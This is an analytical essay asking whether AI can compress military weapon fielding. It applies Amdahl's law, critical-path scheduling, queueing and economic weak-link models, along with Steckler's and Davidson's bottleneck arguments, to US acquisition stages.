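# Amdahl's-law and bottleneck arguments against AI-compressed military fielding

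## The stages of fielding a weapon and the argument that the slowest ones set the delay

Fielding is the whole process of getting from a recognized military need to a working system in the hands of units. For the most expensive American programs, it takes over 12 years on average, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Some forecasters expect advanced AI to cut that time drastically because much of the work is mental, such as working out the physics, drawing the design, and writing the software. People who make the bottleneck argument grant that AI may do this work very fast, but reply that prototypes still have to fly, factories have to retool, and officials and legislators have to give their approval.

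### From a need to the first equipped unit

A fielding effort starts with a gap between what commanders must be able to do and what their forces can do. Analysts study the gap and recommend ways to close it, such as a new weapon, new training or a different organization. If they settle on hardware, they write up the case for it, and the military then sets requirements for what the system must be able to do.

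From 2003 until 2025, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) governed these two stages. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, had to approve the case for a new weapon before a program could go further, according to an older guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. Someone still has to decide what to ask for, but the process has changed. The Pentagon has abolished JCIDS, and the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 significantly modified the council, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

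Funding follows its own schedule. The Pentagon draws up its budget in a yearly cycle, and Congress provides for procurement through two normally annual laws, the authorization act and the appropriations act (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Moving money between cycles is possible but takes a lot of work. Shifting 0.05 percent of the defense budget to Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, took over 40 briefings to Congress, Michael Horowitz says in the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. Horowitz is a political scientist who served in the Pentagon under President Biden.

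Design and prototyping come next. The traditional process has three gates, Milestones A, B and C. At each one, a senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the program may continue. Before Milestone A, analysts compare competing solutions and choose one. After it, engineers mature the risky technologies, and companies may build competing prototypes. Full engineering starts after Milestone B, when designers integrate the subsystems and prepare to manufacture the weapon. Most programs formally begin only at Milestone B, so measuring from that point leaves out years of earlier work.

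Developmental testing checks whether the design is mature and adequate. In operational testing, which US law requires for weapons, equipment and munitions, typical users operate the system under realistic combat conditions. Milestone C allows production to begin at a low rate. The early batches let the manufacturer bring its processes under control and supply units for operational testing. Full-rate production requires enough operational testing, proof that manufacturing is under control, and another approval.

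The last stage is delivery to units. When enough systems have arrived and the program has met other criteria fixed in advance, it reaches initial operational capability (IOC), the date when the first unit can use the new system in operations. Most of the force may well still have its old equipment then, and full operational capability comes later.

Not every weapon passes every gate. According to GAO, program managers have had six routes to choose from since 2020, including the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding and has a five-year target. In November 2025 the Pentagon also renamed the whole apparatus the Warfighting Acquisition System, as Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) describes. These changes have affected who approves the work more than the work itself. New portfolio acquisition executives, for example, are to have power to shift resources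 and adjust requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*.

### The argument, premise by premise

For a unit waiting for a weapon, compression means a shorter total time to fielding. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to field, three of them in design, and AI cuts the design work to three months. The speed-up factor for that stage, its old duration divided by its new one, is 12. The factor for the whole path is only about 1.4, because seven and a quarter years remain. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, generalizes this calculation. An engineer who reports designing missiles twelve times faster may therefore be right, even though the delivery date may barely have moved.

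Written out, the bottleneck argument has five premises.

1. Fielding consists of stages, and most stages cannot start until an earlier one has delivered its result.
2. AI greatly speeds up the stages that consist mainly of thinking, such as analysis, design and software.
3. AI does little for the stages whose pace depends on physical work or on human authority: testing, production, funding and approval.
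4. Those slower stages take up a large part of the original total.
5. Nobody finds a way to shorten, overlap, replace, drop or avoid them.

When AI shortens the thinking time, the total time to field a weapon falls by much less, and the slower stages account for most of the remaining delay.

The fourth premise has to be tested by measurement, and the result surely differs between a bomber and a quadcopter. The fifth usually goes unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. Without it, the argument shows where delay would remain if nobody reacted, which is useful to know but is not a forecast.

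The stages also don't divide neatly into "thinking" and "physical", because a single stage can include both work that AI speeds up and work that it doesn't. Testers spend part of their time planning trials and analyzing data, which AI may well speed up. Designers spend part of theirs waiting for wind tunnel measurements.

### Laboratories, test ranges and factories as the scarce inputs

Sean Lavelle (2025) gives the plainest version of the argument in *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer, imagines a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection. He argues that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step of weapons development, but that once intelligence becomes abundant, the scarce inputs will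 be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and the networks that bring back data from combat.

An AGI may propose a new material, but a laboratory still has to synthesize and measure it. It may design a brilliant aircraft, but a manufacturer then has to reconfigure the assembly line, find raw materials and hire skilled workers. Lavelle judged in January 2025 that robots would not fill the gap soon because they were still clumsy at much of this work, an argument that weakens as they improve. Weapons also need feedback from the front. The P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, had poor range and altitude performance until pilots reported the trouble and engineers gave it the Merlin engine.

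Yet Lavelle expects development to speed up. Near the start of the Modern War Institute essay, Lavelle raises the possibility that the tempo of military innovation could go from decades to weeks, and near the end writes that the development cycle "will accelerate". Lavelle treats the bottlenecks as a reason to build now, and recommends factories that can switch quickly between designs, more test beds, satellite links for every platform, and steady orders for cheap weapons with short lives. This is advice about investment more than a prediction of delay, and people who cite the scarce inputs without the expected acceleration leave out half of the argument.

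Lavelle gives no duration for any stage, however, which leaves the fourth premise untested and limits the essay's use for forecasting. Scarcity is also distinct from slowness, because money can eliminate queues but does much less to shorten steps that must happen in sequence. A second test range, for example, shortens the queue for a range but does not speed up a series of trials in which each flight depends on data from the one before.

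Production shortages would also continue after the first delivery. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that in a war between strong opponents, any system that gives one side an edge becomes an obvious target for the other. A military that had fully absorbed AGI would need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

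### Steckler's eight barriers

Lavelle asks what AI could do for weapons development. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, asks in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) what keeps the force from using AI-enabled systems widely. He takes autonomous drones as his test case, sorts the obstacles into eight groups, and judges how each would fare if a total war with a peer such as China began tomorrow.

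| Barrier | What it covers | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Research still needed before the system works at scale | Money and talent help; the hardest problems may not yield |
| Cultural inertia | Resistance to change within the Pentagon and the services | Persists early on, then gives way as the consequences become real |
| Bureaucratic processes | Policies and procedures for doing business or changing anything | Speeds up along with the politics |
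| Political obstacles | Resistance from legislators, companies, interest groups and voters | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Factories, workers and money for production in quantity | Output rises; expensive labor and missing components remain |
| Testing and evaluation | Proof of safety, performance and reliability | Speeds up, but only to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration complexities | Training units and fitting the system into how they fight | Stays hard whatever the urgency |
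| Oversight constraints | Human decisions in carrying out missions | Some steps speed up; commanders keep authority over force |

These barriers correspond only partly to the stages. Testing and industry each match a single stage fairly well. Bureaucracy and politics affect requirements, funding and every approval, and culture can slow any stage. Integration happens both before and after IOC, because a unit needs some training to use a system at all and much more to use it well. Oversight, as Steckler defines it, mostly concerns missions flown after fielding ends. Steckler calls all eight barriers "bottlenecks", but several are not bottlenecks in the stricter sense of a stage that limits the whole process however fast the others become.

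The last column of the table bears most directly on the argument. The third premise groups physical work and human authority together as things AI cannot speed up. In Steckler's assessment, people under pressure can choose to pass budgets and shorten reviews, but they can't create a battery industry just by deciding to. Drones depend on Chinese batteries, rare earth minerals and simpler chips, and after years of war Ukraine still has not finished replacing Chinese parts.

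This is one analyst's judgment about a war that has not happened, but Ukraine's experience with the F-16 fighter supports part of it. The United States agreed to let Ukraine have the jets in May 2023. The first ones arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently. No speedup in design would have shortened this delay, because the F-16 had long been in service and needed no further design.

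### Adoption, diffusion and organizations

Political scientists made a wider version of this point before anyone applied it to AGI. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which Steckler builds on, the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organization must change to use the new technology at scale. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that a state gains a transformative advantage from its capacity to spread a technology, and he calls the belief that inventing it is enough the "innovation fallacy." Both theories extend past IOC, where most fielding figures stop, so they imply further delay.

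In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz applies this to AI by separating the pace of AI progress from the time it takes to field an aircraft, a distinction that forecasters on both sides tend to miss. Asked about air forces planning for 2040, Horowitz bets that they underestimate how quickly AI will advance, but they may be right about how long a new aircraft will take, given today's design process and manufacturing. Horowitz can imagine that AI will be good enough to fly an uncrewed jet beside crewed fighters, and that factories will be able to build more of these jets for less, but that the aircraft will still not be in service before 2040 "for various bureaucratic and budgetary reasons".

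Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organizational change, more than AI capability, will set the pace of transformation across society as a whole. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They object to stopping once the bottleneck is found, and say the next question is whether people can make the trials themselves faster.

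### The replies

Applied to weapons, that question has at least five answers, all of them attacks on the fifth premise.

- People can shorten a stage from within, as Ukraine did when it cut testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, by Steckler's account.
- They can overlap stages, a practice known as concurrency, for instance by producing before testing ends; the ordinary process already does this on a small scale when early production supplies the test articles.
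- They can replace a stage, or part of one, by letting computer simulation stand in for physical trials.
- They can drop it, as the Pentagon dropped JCIDS.
- They can choose weapons that avoid the slow stages, which is Horowitz's advice on munitions: plants for advanced missiles have limits that nobody can change quickly, so buy cheaper and more numerous "precise mass" weapons as well.

Shortening these stages has drawbacks. JCIDS was slow, but Steckler notes that it also clarified what the military needed, and that without minimum standards companies may not know what to build. Ukraine can test its drones for just two weeks because they are cheap and have human pilots. If one fails, a soldier told Steckler, "we simply stop using it." Steckler would still give a next-generation fighter jet years of evaluation.

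Some of the replies also change what gets fielded. GAO recommends that the Pentagon copy leading companies, which run repeated cycles of design, validation and production, release a usable first version early, and then improve it. A program run that way could reach IOC years sooner with a less capable system. This counts as compression if the early version meets the original need. An early version of a drone that replaces an artillery shell may meet it. A cheap missile that has to be fired in salvos to get through air defenses is harder to judge, because it does part of an expensive missile's job in a different way.

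## Amdahl's law applied to a sequence of stages

The formula that links the speed of one stage to the speed of the whole path comes from a 1960s dispute among computer engineers. Some wanted to build computers from many processors working at once. Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, replied in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that the gain would be smaller than they hoped. About 40 percent of executed instructions went on "data management housekeeping". This work seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors couldn't share it.

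Amdahl thought that designers of a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but were unlikely to cut it to a third. He put the upper limit at five to seven times the speed of a sequential machine. Arithmetic gives roughly the same range. Halving the housekeeping would reduce it from 40 to 20 percent of the original running time, so the job could run at most five times faster, even if the rest took no time. Cutting the housekeeping to a third would raise the limit to seven and a half times. Amdahl concluded that work on parallel processing achieves little unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

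Amdahl (1967) has no equations, as the editors who reprinted it forty years later pointed out. Other engineers supplied the algebra, including John Gustafson, who wrote out the formula in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) to argue against the way people used it.

### The formula for stages in series

Suppose that fielding consists of stages that run strictly one after another. Stage i used to take tᵢ years, and AI divides that time by a speed-up factor sᵢ, which is 1 for any stage that AI leaves alone. Adding up the new durations gives

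new total = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

A simpler version needs only two numbers. Let p be the accelerated share, the fraction of the original total spent in the stages that AI speeds up, and let s be the speed-up factor for all of those stages. If the original total was T, the accelerated stages took pT and now take pT/s. Everything else still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels T and leaves Amdahl's law:

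overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero, and the overall speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). If AI accelerates half of the original time, the ceiling is 2, however good the AI becomes. A tenfold compression is out of reach unless AI accelerates more than 90 percent. The formula also works backwards. To halve the total with stages that run ten times faster, AI has to accelerate about 56 percent of the original time. (For economists, the elasticity of substitution between the speeds of the stages, a number for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, is one half here, low enough for the slow stages to dominate.)

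In this formula, p is the accelerated share of calendar time. It is easy to mistakenly use a share of cost, labor or tasks, which can differ a lot from the share of time. A design stage may employ most of a program's engineers but take only a third of its years.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the same arithmetic to AI-aided chip design and adds a term for the time people spend managing and checking the AI's work. In Wang's most optimistic scenario, AI speeds up design by a factor of eight and verification by a factor of four, but fabrication by a factor of only 1.1. A chip that has to go through fabrication and qualification then arrives in half the time. A reusable block of circuitry, which only needs an accepted design and no manufacturing, arrives in a third of the time. Wang made up these inputs to illustrate the method, so the results are not forecasts. They do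 show that the overall speed-up depends on how much physical work lies between the design and the user, and there would probably be a similar difference between an aircraft and a software update for a drone.

### An invented 12-year program

A hypothetical program takes 12 years: 2 for requirements and funding, 4 for design, 3 for testing and 3 for production. The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If AI speeds up only design, the accelerated share is one third.

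| Case | Requirements and funding | Design | Testing | Production | Overlap | Total years | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8.4 | 1.43 |
| Instant design | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Design ten times faster, shorter approvals and testing | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6.4 | 1.88 |
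| The same, with production starting during testing | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 2.45 |

Making design instant rather than ten times faster saves less than five months, so a forecast of the total time depends little on whether AI speeds up design by a factor of 10 or 1,000.

The last two rows drop the assumption that nobody shortens or overlaps the slow stages. Officials cut a year from approvals, testers cut a year from trials, and the manufacturer starts production 1.5 years before testing ends. These changes save 3.5 years, almost as much as AI saved in design. In this example, the program takes 8.4 years with AI alone, 8.5 with these reforms alone, and 4.9 with both. The combined speedup of 2.45 is larger than the product of the separate speedups, which is about 2, because each year saved is a larger fraction of a shorter program. Faster design therefore makes it more worthwhile to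 shorten testing and approval.

Amdahl expected something of this kind in computing. In his 1967 paper, he argued for improving the single processor, but conceded that nobody could easily foresee how engineers would get past the bottlenecks in a sequential machine. He quoted the congressman Adam Clayton Powell, "Keep the faith, baby!", since engineers had overcome one obstacle after another before.

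### Steps that run side by side

Real programs run some stages in parallel. One team may design an airframe while another develops the engine, and testing can't start until both have finished. The total time then depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a guide to judging program schedules, uses the critical path to find the earliest possible completion date. Steps off the path have float, meaning they can slip by some amount without delaying that date.

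The calculation replaces some of the sums with maximums, because a step can start only when the last of its predecessors has finished. Suppose that in the invented program the four years of design are airframe work, and that engine development runs alongside and takes 3.5 years, which leaves the engine half a year of float. If AI cuts the airframe work to 0.4 years but doesn't shorten engine development, testing can begin only half a year earlier, and the program takes 11.5 years instead of the 8.4 that Amdahl's law gives.

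James Kelley and Morgan Walker developed the critical-path method in the 1950s at Remington Rand, a computer maker, and the chemical company DuPont. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes its first test, on the plans for a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical. Kelley and Walker calculated that by speeding up only the critical jobs, the builders could finish two months early at no extra cost, and another two months early for 1 percent more in direct costs. The computer also identified seven of the 156 deliveries as critical, including three that DuPont's ordinary schedulers had left off their own list.

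This was a planning exercise, and the builders did not run the project on the new schedule. But it gives a reason to distrust confident claims about where a program's bottleneck lies, including claims that it must be testing or approval. A modest AI speedup can move the delivery date by months if it shortens work on the critical path, but speeding up work that has float leaves the date unchanged. Gains also get harder to find as planners shorten a project, because more of its jobs become critical and each job has a minimum length, which Kelley and Walker call its crash duration.

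The series formula overstates the time a program needs if people can start one stage before the previous one ends. Project managers call this "fast tracking", and they call adding people or equipment to a job "crashing". GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* warns that crashing costs more and may reduce quality if the new workers have less experience, while fast tracking can overstretch resources and create risk when people do in parallel what they should ideally do in sequence. The 4.9 years in the table is correct only if testing finds no fault serious enough to make the manufacturer rebuild what it has already produced. We can learn how often such faults turn up only from the history of concurrent programs.

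### Designs that change how long testing takes

Amdahl's law assumes that each slow stage takes as long as it did before. This is probably its weakest assumption for weapons, because much of the time in testing is spent finding faults, fixing them and testing again, and a better design should have fewer faults.

Wang makes this point about chips. The expected delivery time is the time for a clean first pass plus, for each kind of failure, its probability multiplied by the delay it causes. Suppose testing in the invented program takes two years if nothing fails, with a 50 percent chance of a failure that adds two more, for an expected total of three years. If AI-aided design lowers the chance of that failure to 20 percent, expected testing time falls to 2.4 years, although no single trial runs faster. If design is also ten times faster, the whole program takes 7.8 years, compared with 8.4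 from faster design alone.

Making design slower might even help. In this example, three more months of checking would be worthwhile if they prevented the same failures. Wang suspects that avoiding repeated fabrication may matter more in chip design than any local speed-up, but does not estimate how likely repeats are or claim that present AI agents make them less likely. This is also only a possibility for weapons until someone measures it.

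Faster design can also lengthen the later stages. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives a stream of tasks. AI drafts each answer quickly and people check it, but some errors escape and come back later as rework. The average time per task can fall while the average wait grows, because a few tasks need long repairs that delay everything behind them. Reviewers under pressure also have a rational reason to check fewer drafts, even as more errors arrive.

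The average wait in this model is the product of the average time per task, a measure of how much that time varies, and a congestion factor, u/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of the team's capacity in use. The congestion factor is 4 at 80 percent of capacity and 19 at 95 percent, so about a fifth more work makes the average wait nearly five times as long. A test range doesn't fit this model exactly, since its managers schedule trials and can move urgent ones forward. But if a busy range suddenly received a fifth more prototypes, it would probably delay all of them, and AI would then have lengthened a stage that Amdahl's law treats as constant.

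*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates software teams that use AI to write more code. Teams with spare review capacity deliver faster, while the others build up a queue. Once their reviewers have no time left, each change takes at least five times as long to reach users as it did before. By the same reasoning, military fielding benefits from faster design only if test ranges and approval offices have spare capacity.

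### Gustafson's reply: a bigger task in the same time

Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. The serial part took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the running time. Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but the team got 1,016 to 1,021.

The algebra was not at fault. Amdahl's law compares the old and new times for the same task, and people who get a more powerful computer rarely run the same task. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, until the job again takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the machine and the serial work mostly doesn't, so the serial share shrinks. Gustafson therefore held running time constant and asked how much longer the old machine would need for the bigger job. If N is the number of processors and q is the serial share of the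 time on the new machine, then

scaled speed-up = N + (1 − N) × q

In the invented program, designers who work ten times faster might still spend four years on design but do work that used to take 40. With the other stages still taking eight years, the program would do in 12 years what once took 48, a scaled speed-up of 4, but the first unit would still wait 12 years.

So Gustafson's reply is right about how much a program can accomplish, but it doesn't help a unit that is waiting for delivery. That unit may even be worse off if the people who write requirements respond to faster design by asking for a more ambitious aircraft, because the added work will use up some of the time saved. The reply does support the case for compression when designers use the extra work to make a weapon easier to test or build, since more effort in one stage then shortens the others.

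### Stages that AI speeds up only in part

Testing mixes thinking with physical work, so the size of the accelerated share depends on how finely one divides the stages. Suppose that planning trials and analyzing data take up one of the three years of testing in the invented program, and that AI does this work ten times faster too. Testing then takes 2.1 years and the whole program 7.5. The accelerated share rises from a third to five twelfths, which raises the ceiling on the overall speedup from 1.5 to 1.71.

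Chip manufacturing also combines computation with physical work. Wang notes that the chip designer NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC and the software company Synopsys reported computing some masks, the stencils for printing circuits, 40 to 60 times faster. The wafers still had to be fabricated, which took about 12 weeks on average according to a 2021 industry account. Applying the 40-fold speed-up to the whole manufacturing stage would therefore be a much larger error than treating the stage as purely physical and missing the large speed-up in computation.

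*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies a similar all-or-nothing split to the human work of directing AI agents. In the model, each decision is either routine enough for the AI to handle or new enough to need a person. Liang acknowledges that real decisions lie on a spectrum, and that an agent may get some of them right 70 percent of the time. Human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as each decision has some chance of needing a person. Liang treats physical work and regulatory approval as a separate delay. For fielding, this suggests that there may be a limit to how much AI can shorten even the design stage, because someone has to say what the weapon is for and check that the AI's work fits that purpose.

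The share of the work that AI can speed up, p, can also change as AI improves. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labor make up about 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would limit the speed-up to tenfold. Duraisamy also warns that the proportions could shift once AI crosses a threshold of ability. In fielding, the obvious threshold is robots that can do the work of technicians and machinists. Amdahl's law with today's p would then understate the speed-up, perhaps badly, and forecasters cannot tell from the formula when to change p.

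### One system's delay and the number fielded each year

A military can field more new systems per year without getting any one of them sooner. If it starts one 12-year program every year, it has 12 in progress, and one new system reaches units each year. If AI lets the same designers handle three times as many programs, and budgets, test ranges and factories grow to match, the military can start three a year. Each program still takes 12 years, so new systems begin arriving at three a year only 12 years after the change. If AI instead cuts each program to 8.4 years and the military still starts only one a year, deliveries bunch up temporarily and then return to one a year, with more recent designs.

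AI productivity figures often measure output per year or per worker, so using them in Amdahl's law as if they measured delay is a mistake. According to an analysis Wang cites, AI increases equipment output by 3 to 5 percent in some chip factories. Wang points out that this need not mean any particular chip is delivered sooner.

For a force that expects a war in three years, how long a single system takes to field matters most. Over a long rivalry, the number of new systems also matters and can partly make up for slow fielding. A military with 36 programs under way is more likely than one with 12 to have something suitable near completion when a need appears, so its commanders could get a weapon quickly even if no program had moved faster.

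### Davidson's argument: a delay measured in technology

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a constant delay does more harm as technology speeds up. If technology advances at g times its past pace, a delay of d years puts a force d × g years of past progress behind the newest designs. In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, Davidson considers a 30-fold speedup and a three-year procurement delay. The equipment would be 90 years behind, which Davidson rounds up to "effectively 100 years outdated." Even a one-year delay would leave it 30 years behind.

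Davidson worries that a company, or a clique inside the government, might exploit this by bypassing procurement. The US military spends about $1 trillion a year, and Davidson suggests that such a group might defeat it with a hundredth of that, $10 billion, by using technology 30 to 100 years more advanced. Davidson gives no calculation for the hundredth. It's also not clear that the group would escape most of the delay, because it would avoid approvals but still have to test prototypes and build weapons in quantity, both in secret.

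Against another state, the advantage depends on the difference between the two sides' fielding delays. If research runs at 30 times today's pace and both sides take three years to field equipment, both fight with equipment 90 years behind their laboratories, measured at today's pace, and neither gains from it. If one takes three years and the other two, the slower side is 30 years behind, assuming that their laboratories are level. That gap could decide a war, whereas a side that is a year slower today is only a year behind, so the bottleneck would matter far more than it does now.

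The bottleneck may not last. Davidson's calculation assumes the three-year delay, and the support for slow adoption is what people in Washington have said in conversation. Officials would also have a very strong reason to shorten a delay during which 90 years' worth of progress takes place. Davidson's first proposal is to shorten it, probably by automating procurement. The second is to hold back rapid technological progress until procurement has become very fast and safe, and the third is to improve monitoring for secret weapons projects. Officials would have little time to react, however, because if they took a year to agree on a reform, another 30 years' worth of progress would take place in the meantime.

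The factor of 30 needs as much scrutiny as the three-year delay. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. At that factor of ten, a three-year delay would equal 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions measuring progress in this way, because economic growth may be a poor guide to when a particular technology arrives. "A century of progress" could include vast advances in software and hardly any in rocket motors.

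Amdahl's law applies to weapons research as well as to fielding, because weapons technology advances partly through physical trials. If experiments that AI can't speed up take a fifth of each research cycle, progress can be at most five times faster, and a three-year delay means falling behind by at most 15 years of progress at the earlier pace. Progress can be 30 times faster only if such experiments take less than a thirtieth of the original cycle. *The industrial explosion*, an essay about how fast AI and robots could multiply physical production, argues that some kinds of technology might not advance faster until that expansion has begun, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure for their experiments.

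This creates a tension in Davidson's argument. If trials are slow, designs will not improve 30 times faster, and the gap will be smaller than Davidson says. If researchers can run trials fast enough to sustain that pace, military testers could use many of the same methods, and most of the remaining delay would come from approval, funding and production. The tension is only partial, because researchers can run a thousand experiments side by side, while a single aircraft has to pass its own trials in order. Davidson's scenario is most plausible where physical trials matter least and the delay is mainly bureaucratic, as with software for drones that a force already owns.

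## Economic models of weak links from Baumol to the O-ring

Economists have studied for decades how much an economy gains when some kinds of work become far more productive and others hardly improve. Most of their models concern output, whereas Amdahl's law concerns time, but the mathematics is closely related. Many include people who respond to a bottleneck by moving money, workers or effort toward it, which Amdahl's law leaves out.

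### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the basic pattern in 1967, the year of Amdahl's paper. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often come to make up less of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, make up more. A barber today cuts hair about as fast as a barber did a century ago. But barbers could take other jobs, so their pay has to roughly keep up with pay elsewhere, and haircuts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

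The same thing has happened to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Yet the share of American business income going to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 percent, because computing became cheap faster than people found valuable uses for more of it.

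Something like this should happen inside a weapon program. Suppose design accounts for 40 of every 100 dollars spent, and AI cuts its cost by a factor of ten. The program now costs 64 dollars. The other stages still cost 60 dollars, but their share of spending has risen from 60 to 94 percent. Managers looking for savings will turn to testing and production because little is left to save in design.

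But a step's share of cost is a poor guide to how long it takes. In the invented program, requirements and funding account for almost a quarter of the 8.4 years the program still takes after AI speeds up design, but they may cost little more than salaries. Baumol's mechanism also works through wages, and a raise for test engineers makes a flight trial more expensive without lengthening it.

### How strongly a weak part holds back the whole

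Economists often put the elasticity of substitution, the measure of how easily one input makes up for another, into a constant-elasticity production function, where they write it as σ:

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, each X is the amount of one input, and the weights a add up to one. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the term for an input that grows without limit shrinks to zero, and the scarce inputs keep Y finite. Jones and Tonetti call these scarce inputs weak links.

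The elasticity of one half in Amdahl's law makes ρ equal to −1, and the function becomes

Y = 1 / (a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + … + aₙ/Xₙ)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, the kind of average that gives a driver's overall speed on a trip with fast and slow stretches. If each X is a stage's speed-up factor and each weight is that stage's share of the original time, then with only two groups of stages, one that AI speeds up and one that it doesn't, the function is Amdahl's 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

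If σ is zero, the smallest input alone sets the output. Suppose a military has a steady pipeline that can complete 10 designs, 2 test campaigns and 3 production starts a year. It gets two new systems a year. If AI raises the number of designs to 100, it still gets two, and the other designs wait or are shelved. One more test campaign would raise output to three systems, but any further increase would require more production starts as well as more testing. The extra designs may still be useful if officials can pick out the best two, but this would improve the quality of the systems without increasing their number.

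One half and zero can both be right for the same military, because the first applies to the time it takes to field one system and the second to the number of systems fielded each year.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks originally account for a share c of total cost, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

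At an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling, with a share of cost in place of a share of time. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the American economy. Design is also a third of the invented program, so the same numbers apply to both.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doing a third of the work infinitely well |
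|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labor, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. These estimates come from whole industries, so they are only weak evidence of whether excellent design can make up for slow testing.

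A low elasticity of substitution between tasks also doesn't determine how each task is done. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, but machines can completely replace people within a task. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, a missile program may need evidence that the missile works, but it might get some of that evidence from simulation instead of flight tests. So someone can accept that testing is essential and still expect it to become much faster.

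### The O-ring model

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, builds a model of production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the product's full value that remains, on average, after a worker has performed the task. Leaving out capital and other constants, expected output is the product of the qualities:

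q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Quantity cannot replace quality in Kremer's O-ring model. In his example, a restaurant can't make up for the lack of one good chef by hiring two mediocre ones.

Suppose a program has ten stages, nine with a quality of 0.95 and one with a quality of 0.6. The product of these qualities is 0.38, so the program delivers on average 38 percent of what it could. If AI makes the nine good stages perfect, the product rises only to 0.6.

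However, fixing the weak stage is now worth more. Raising its quality from 0.6 to 0.7 would have added 0.06 to the result before AI improved the other stages, and now adds 0.10. If that improvement costs 0.08 of the program's full value, it would have lost money before but is a good investment now. The model therefore implies that better design should lead to stronger efforts to improve testing or production, which the bottleneck argument's fifth premise rules out.

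Kremer uses the same logic to explain why firms with excellent workers in most jobs pay the most for an excellent worker in the remaining job. In a version of his model where tasks are done in sequence, the best workers do the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A military that applied this reasoning would put some of its best people into late testing and early production, where a mistake can waste years of design work.

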